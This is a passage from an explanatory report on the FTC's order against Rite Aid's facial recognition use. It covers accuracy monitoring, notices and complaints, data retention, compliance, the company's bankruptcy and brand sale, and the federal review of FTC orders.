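- It has reason to believe that inaccurate outputs could cause consumers substantial harm, and changes to the program have not substantially eliminated the risk in time.

The evidence must come from tests or studies that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts. The order sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the hypothetical store, where 31 per cent of alerts are correct, could use its system.

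In ordinary language, an alert with a 31 per cent chance of being right is not "likely to be accurate". The vendor could reply that the system reaches the right result for about 99.9 per cent of visitors. The definition of inaccurate output gives this argument some support because it includes false negatives, which suggests that not issuing an alert also counts as an output. But only 1 in 2,000 of this store's visitors is enrolled, so a system that never issued an alert would be right for 99.95 per cent of them. The share of alerts that are correct is a more sensible measure, since staff confront shoppers because of alerts.

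The risk of harm depends on what staff do after an alert. If two trained employees have to compare the pictures before anyone approaches the shopper, they may dismiss most false alerts without the shopper noticing. If staff have to approach the person and ask them to leave, as with most of Rite Aid's enrolments, then in each store about one innocent visitor a day could face an accusation. The company would then find it very hard to show that it had substantially eliminated the risk.

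In its guidance for businesses, the FTC said Rite Aid would need "solid proof" of accuracy and must shut a system down if it has reason to believe that inaccuracies contribute to a risk of harm. The order is slightly more lenient because it lets the company try to fix the problem first.

### New Zealand's supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island trialled facial recognition in 25 New Zealand supermarkets from February to September 2024. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the system issued 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208, or about 69 per cent, were confirmed matches. The regulator found that the trial complied with the country's Privacy Act and reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violent incidents.

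The process required at least two authorised employees to verify a match before anyone approached the shopper. Staff still approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave, according to a news report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*.

The true number may be higher. Sagen's critical guest post for a civil liberties group, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, counted 117 possible verification failures in the regulator's report. In 70 of these cases, the store's notes did not make clear whether the person was a match or whether staff had approached them. These gaps in the records are not proven mistakes, but they leave the error rate uncertain.

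New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner could not be fully confident that the technology treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, because overseas developers had built it without training data for New Zealand's population. The office said businesses must use the technology only with robust procedures, including human checks.

### A baseline and its critics

Morrison Foerster reported that Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who issued the order, called it "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like". Bedoya wanted companies to think carefully about when to enrol people in automated systems at all, and said future violators should be ready to accept an independent assessor. Provision III does not require an independent assessor for Rite Aid, which assesses its own system and reports to its own board.

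Kilpatrick Townsend's *Companies deploying facial recognition continue to be watched* notes that Commissioner Bedoya urged legislators who wanted stronger protection against biometric surveillance to write it into law.

The privacy group EPIC wants to ban facial recognition. In *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, EPIC senior counsel Jeramie Scott argued that businesses' use of the technology contributes to the over-policing of communities of colour. Better accuracy would not answer that objection. The order's duty to stop using a system because of harm applies only to harm from inaccurate outputs, so it would not help someone whom staff correctly recognised and turned away from the only nearby pharmacy.

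## Informing shoppers, answering complaints and proving compliance

Rite Aid kept its face-matching system secret from shoppers. If the company uses another automated biometric system, the order requires it to tell people about the system, explain any harmful action it takes because of the system's output, and answer their complaints. It must set up procedures for notices and complaints before the system starts.

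These duties apply only to systems used under the order, which does not require Rite Aid to contact anyone its staff misidentified between 2012 and 2020. Contacting most of those people would have been impractical because camera footage does not include their addresses. But some had complained to the company, which presumably had contact details for at least a few of them, so the FTC could have required Rite Aid to send them letters at little cost.

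### Signs, enrolment notices and action notices

The order requires notice at different points, and someone wrongly accused of theft might receive only some of it.

| Notice | Who receives it | When | Contents | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sign or online disclosure | Everyone who visits the store, website or app | While the system is in use | Types of biometric information and output, all purposes, actions staff may take, and when the company deletes the data | None |
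| Enrolment notice | Anyone the company adds to the gallery | Before enrolment or promptly afterwards | The reason, including any incident; how to get a copy of the sample; how long the company will keep it; contact details for complaints | Safety concerns or the nature of the incident make notice impossible |
| Action notice | Anyone against whom the company takes a potentially harmful action in connection with an output | Before the action or, if that is not feasible, at the same time | Date, approximate time and place of the output; what the company did and how that relates to the output; contact details for complaints | Same as for enrolment |

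A sign must stand out, use plain language and appear in English, Spanish and any other language in which the store provides signs. A sticker saying "biometric system in use" would fail because it would not explain what the system is used to decide about people or what staff might do as a result. A sign for a voice system could say that the store records customers' voices at the pharmacy counter and compares them with recordings of people suspected of prescription fraud, that staff may refuse service after a match, and that the company deletes customers' recordings after a day.

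The deadline for posting signs was 30 days after the order took effect, which makes little sense for a system introduced years later. The safest reading is that signs must be up when such a system starts. Some shoppers who see the signs could go elsewhere, but the order gives no one the right to opt out and still use the store.

Enrolment notices are harder to deliver. Most of Rite Aid's watchlist entries had no name by July 2020, so the company could not have posted a letter to those people. If a thief runs off before anyone learns who they are, the nature of the incident probably excuses the lack of notice. Rite Aid would find it much harder to justify giving no notice if staff had photographed the person's driving licence, unless they had a safety concern, such as a threat of violence.

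A company could abuse this exception by treating every suspected theft as an incident that makes notice impossible. An inspector could check for this by comparing the number of enrolments with the number of notices and reading the reasons recorded for the difference. The order does not specifically require a log of reasons, but Rite Aid must keep all records needed to show full compliance.

The action notice applies even if the match is correct. It covers actions that could cause physical, financial or reputational harm, including telling the police about an output. These harms do not include severe emotional distress, although the monitoring program must address that risk, so discreetly following a shopper might require no notice. The omission could matter in practice. According to the FTC, a picture enrolled near Seattle set off alerts in other cities that were probably false, and the alerts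 led staff, mostly in New York, to watch shoppers more closely.

### Following one complaint

The complaint procedure could help a family like that of the 11-year-old girl who was allegedly searched. Suppose a system used under the order led to a similar search, and the girl's mother complained by email on 1 June.

The mother and her daughter might already have seen a sign at the entrance. Under the order, staff would also have had to give the girl a written notice before the search or, if that was not feasible, during it. The notice would have described when and where the alert occurred, what staff did and how the alert led to it. Without the notice, the family might not have known that software was involved. The order does not say that a parent must receive a child's notice, though a sensible company would give it to the parent as well.

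The company would have until 8 June to confirm in writing that it had received the complaint, and to say that it would investigate and report its conclusions within 30 days. It would have to reply by the same means the mother had used, unless she had chosen another when complaining.

The investigation has to cover the output and the staff's response to it. To check the output, the company would compare the girl's image with the enrolled one and look for likely causes of the error, such as a blurred picture. If it found that the match was false, the error would count towards the two errors that require the company to remove a picture from the gallery.

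Reviewing the staff's response could reveal a problem that an investigation of the software alone would miss. None of the alert instructions listed by the FTC told employees to search anyone, so those instructions would not have justified the search even if the match had been correct.

If the company confirmed receipt on 8 June, it would have to give the mother a written answer by 8 July, 37 days after she complained. In that answer, the company must state whether the output was inaccurate, explain the basis for that conclusion and describe in general terms what it did about the complaint. It must also investigate whether its employees behaved properly, but it need not tell her what it concluded.

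The order also doesn't give the family a right to compensation or an appeal to someone outside the company. Only people enrolled in the gallery have a right to a copy of a biometric sample, so the girl could not use that right to see the picture the system had wrongly matched to her. The procedure would have given her family an explanation and a written record, which could help them if they sued. Preventing the search would have depended on better training and a more accurate system.

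Complaints can also reveal patterns that individual stores miss. Several shoppers told Rite Aid they thought staff had stopped them because of racial profiling, and the company learned from complaints that unauthorised employees were using the system. A company that answered each complaint separately could meet every deadline without noticing these patterns. To find them, it would need to count complaints by store, employee and enrolled picture, and by race where people mentioned it.

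### How long the company may keep biometric data

Rite Aid may no longer keep watchlist images indefinitely, as it allegedly did before. It must write a retention schedule for each type of biometric information before it introduces a system. The schedule must state why Rite Aid collects the information, the deadline for deleting it and the reasons for that deadline.

The deadline cannot be more than five years, unless a law requires the company to keep the data longer or the person has given affirmative express consent within the previous five years. The consent exception will rarely apply to suspected thieves, who are unlikely to agree to stay on a watchlist.

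The company may keep data for at most five years and must delete it sooner if it no longer reasonably needs it. A system that compares every visitor with a gallery collects data about many people who match nobody in it. The company has little reason to keep a recording of someone's voice once the comparison has found no match, though it might need the data briefly to investigate a complaint. Setting a five-year deadline for every type of data would therefore probably breach the order.

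The company must also consider whether old samples make errors more likely. This matters especially for children, since a recording of an 11-year-old's voice would be a poor basis for recognising the same person at 16. The FTC alleged that some of the people Rite Aid enrolled or approached were children. An inspector could check compliance by finding the oldest samples in the gallery and its backups and asking why the company still had them.

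### Certificates, reports and inspections

Every year from 5 March 2025, Rite Aid must send the FTC a certificate from its chief executive or, if it no longer has one, another senior manager or officer. The certificate must state that the company has met the order's requirements and that the signatory knows of no material breach that the company has neither corrected nor disclosed to the FTC. The signatory can therefore leave out a breach that the company has corrected. For example, if a store had posted no signs for ten months, the company could put them up, and the signatory would not have to mention the lapse.

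Rite Aid also had to submit a detailed compliance report on 5 March 2025, sworn under penalty of perjury. The company had to explain whether and how it was complying with each provision and what it had changed. The order requires only one such report, but the FTC can demand more with 14 days' notice.

The company must create compliance records for twenty years and keep each for five. These include complaints and replies, the material used for every system assessment, and anything that tends to show a breach of the order. The company's files should therefore still show a breach that it corrected and left out of its certificate.

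The FTC can inspect those files, question people under oath and interview employees who agree to talk. Its staff may also pose as customers, for example to check the signs in a store or to see how long the company takes to answer a complaint.

### Information security

The order's longest set of requirements covers information security, the subject of the 2010 order that Rite Aid allegedly broke. Rite Aid had 90 days to set up a written program to protect customers' personal information. The company must encrypt health and financial data, use login checks that resist phishing, test its networks for weaknesses every four months and simulate a break-in every year. Before giving a vendor access to data, it must obtain documents about that vendor's security. It must also require the vendor to report a suspected breach within 72 hours.

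An independent assessor approved by the FTC must examine this program, first after 180 days and then every two years. The assessor cannot rely mainly on what managers say and must explain why the evidence was sufficient.

The order does not require an outside assessor to examine the biometric monitoring program. Biometric data fall under the security rules, so an assessor could check whether a gallery was encrypted or whether too many employees had access to it, but would not have to check whether the system matched the right people. A company could therefore pass the independent assessment even if false matches regularly led its staff to pursue innocent shoppers.

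Rite Aid discovered a data breach in June 2024 that affected about 2.2 million people, according to ElevenFlo, a service that tracks bankruptcy cases. The order's new security program was due on 3 June at the earliest, so the breach alone does not prove that Rite Aid violated the order. The company later settled a class action over the breach for $6.8 million. Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid $6.8 Million Data Breach Settlement Gets Final Nod* (2025) reported payments of about $38 for most people who claimed.

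### The second bankruptcy

Rite Aid filed for its second bankruptcy on 5 May 2025, less than a year after leaving the first. The order required it to notify the FTC of the filing within 14 days. On 15 May, an FTC spokesperson said the agency was "taking steps to make sure it complies with that order", according to Bloomberg Government's *Rite Aid Sale of Customer Health Data Looms as Security Concern* (2025). The article does not describe those steps.

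The main company in the new bankruptcy was New Rite Aid, LLC, which the order does not name. The spokesperson's statement suggests that the FTC still considered the business bound by the order after its first reorganisation.

On 21 May, the bankruptcy court approved the sale of pharmacy assets from more than 810 locations, according to Rite Aid's *Debtors' Reply in Support of Sale of Thrifty Assets and Certain Pharmacy Assets*. CVS, Walgreens and others took over prescription files. The last 89 stores closed on 3 October, according to ElevenFlo, and the bankruptcy plan took effect on 31 December.

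After the closures, the ban had little practical effect because Rite Aid no longer had stores where it could install facial recognition. The order would still stop it from helping another retailer use the technology.

They also made compliance harder to check. ElevenFlo reports that the drug distributor McKesson received ownership of the reorganised companies, while a liquidating trust took over the remaining claims. The order still requires the companies it binds to provide annual certificates and preserve records, but it is not clear who would sign the certificates or hold the old files. McKesson's ownership would not by itself put its other businesses under the order, because the definition of a covered business extends to companies that Rite Aid owns or controls, not to those that own Rite Aid.

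### The sale of the name and loyalty data

In October 2025, Rite Aid put its brand, website address and some customer loyalty data up for sale. Retail TouchPoints' *Rite Aid IP, Private Label Brands up for Sale* (2025) noted that prescription files were not included. By December, Rite Aid had a buyer at $7.8 million. The sale agreement listed the buyer as Rite Aid LLC, also known as PMDLabs Inc. The sale needed court approval, and Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Seeks Nod on $7.8 Million Intellectual Property Sale* (2025) gave 15 December as the hearing date.

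The sale probably went through, although no court order approving it has been found. Rite Aid's lawyers at Paul, Weiss said in the firm's *Restructuring Department Bulletin* (2026) that the company had sold "certain intellectual property", but they did not name the buyer. The Rite Aid website now carries a message from a "new team" that says it did not run the old company. The team says the stores will not return, but it plans to open an online pharmacy. The message does not name the website's legal owner.

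Whether the order binds the buyer is unresolved. The order covers Rite Aid's "successors and assigns", and the buyer would have acquired Rite Aid's name, website and some customer data. The website also describes the business as "that Rite Aid". On a broad reading of the order, these facts make the buyer a successor or assign.

That reading is doubtful. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), a case about a labour board order, the Supreme Court said that whether a buyer is bound depends on its conduct and its actual relationship with the original company, and that the words "successors and assigns" do not settle the question. A new team that bought a name and some data, but no stores, is much less like the old Rite Aid than a company that took over the whole business. If those words alone were enough, CVS might have to follow the facial recognition ban in its own stores because it bought Rite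 Aid's prescription files.

Bankruptcy law may also protect the buyer, because a court can approve a sale "free and clear" of existing claims and interests. Rite Aid proposed those terms for the sales of its ice cream business and some pharmacy assets in June 2025. The brand sale may have had the same terms, but whether they would remove duties under an FTC order would depend on the sale documents and possibly on a later court ruling.

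On the available evidence, owning the brand alone probably does not bind the buyer to the FTC order, but it would be unwise to assume so without asking the FTC. The answer could affect the planned online pharmacy. If the pharmacy asked customers to upload a selfie so software could check their identity before they could buy anything, it would be using facial recognition to control access to goods. If the order bound the buyer, the ban would prohibit this until around March 2029, unless the check qualified for the narrow medical exclusion.

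In March 2025, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson warned that any buyer of the genetic testing company 23andMe would have to keep 23andMe's privacy promises. Bloomberg Government wrote that "the same requirements" would apply to Rite Aid's buyer. Those requirements would limit how the buyer could use customer data, including loyalty data, but they would not extend the facial recognition ban to the buyer.

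### The federal review of FTC orders

In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for a review of all final FTC orders, which would include Rite Aid's, and for the agency to seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

In December 2025, the FTC used that policy to set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant. The order had barred Rytr from offering a service that generates customer reviews, because the FTC believed people could use it to write false ones. The agency concluded that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

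The Rite Aid order would be harder to set aside on the same grounds as the Rytr order, because the FTC alleged that Rite Aid's own employees acted on false matches and harmed shoppers, while the Rytr case was largely about what customers might do with the tool. Supporters of a change could still argue that the order's testing and assessment rules are too expensive, particularly for systems that do not use faces.

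The FTC's leadership has changed as well. Ferguson voted against the Rytr order in 2024 but had no vote on the Rite Aid order, which the FTC issued a few weeks before he joined. Under Ferguson, the FTC said in May 2025 that it was ensuring Rite Aid's compliance, but that was before the White House called for the review.

There is no sign that the FTC has changed the Rite Aid order, but the order's status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. In January 2026, the FTC's page on the court case still described the five-year ban and mentioned no change. The page is limited evidence, because the agency would make any change in its own proceeding, Docket C-4308. The agency reopened that docket in 2024, according to its *Decision*, and could do so again.
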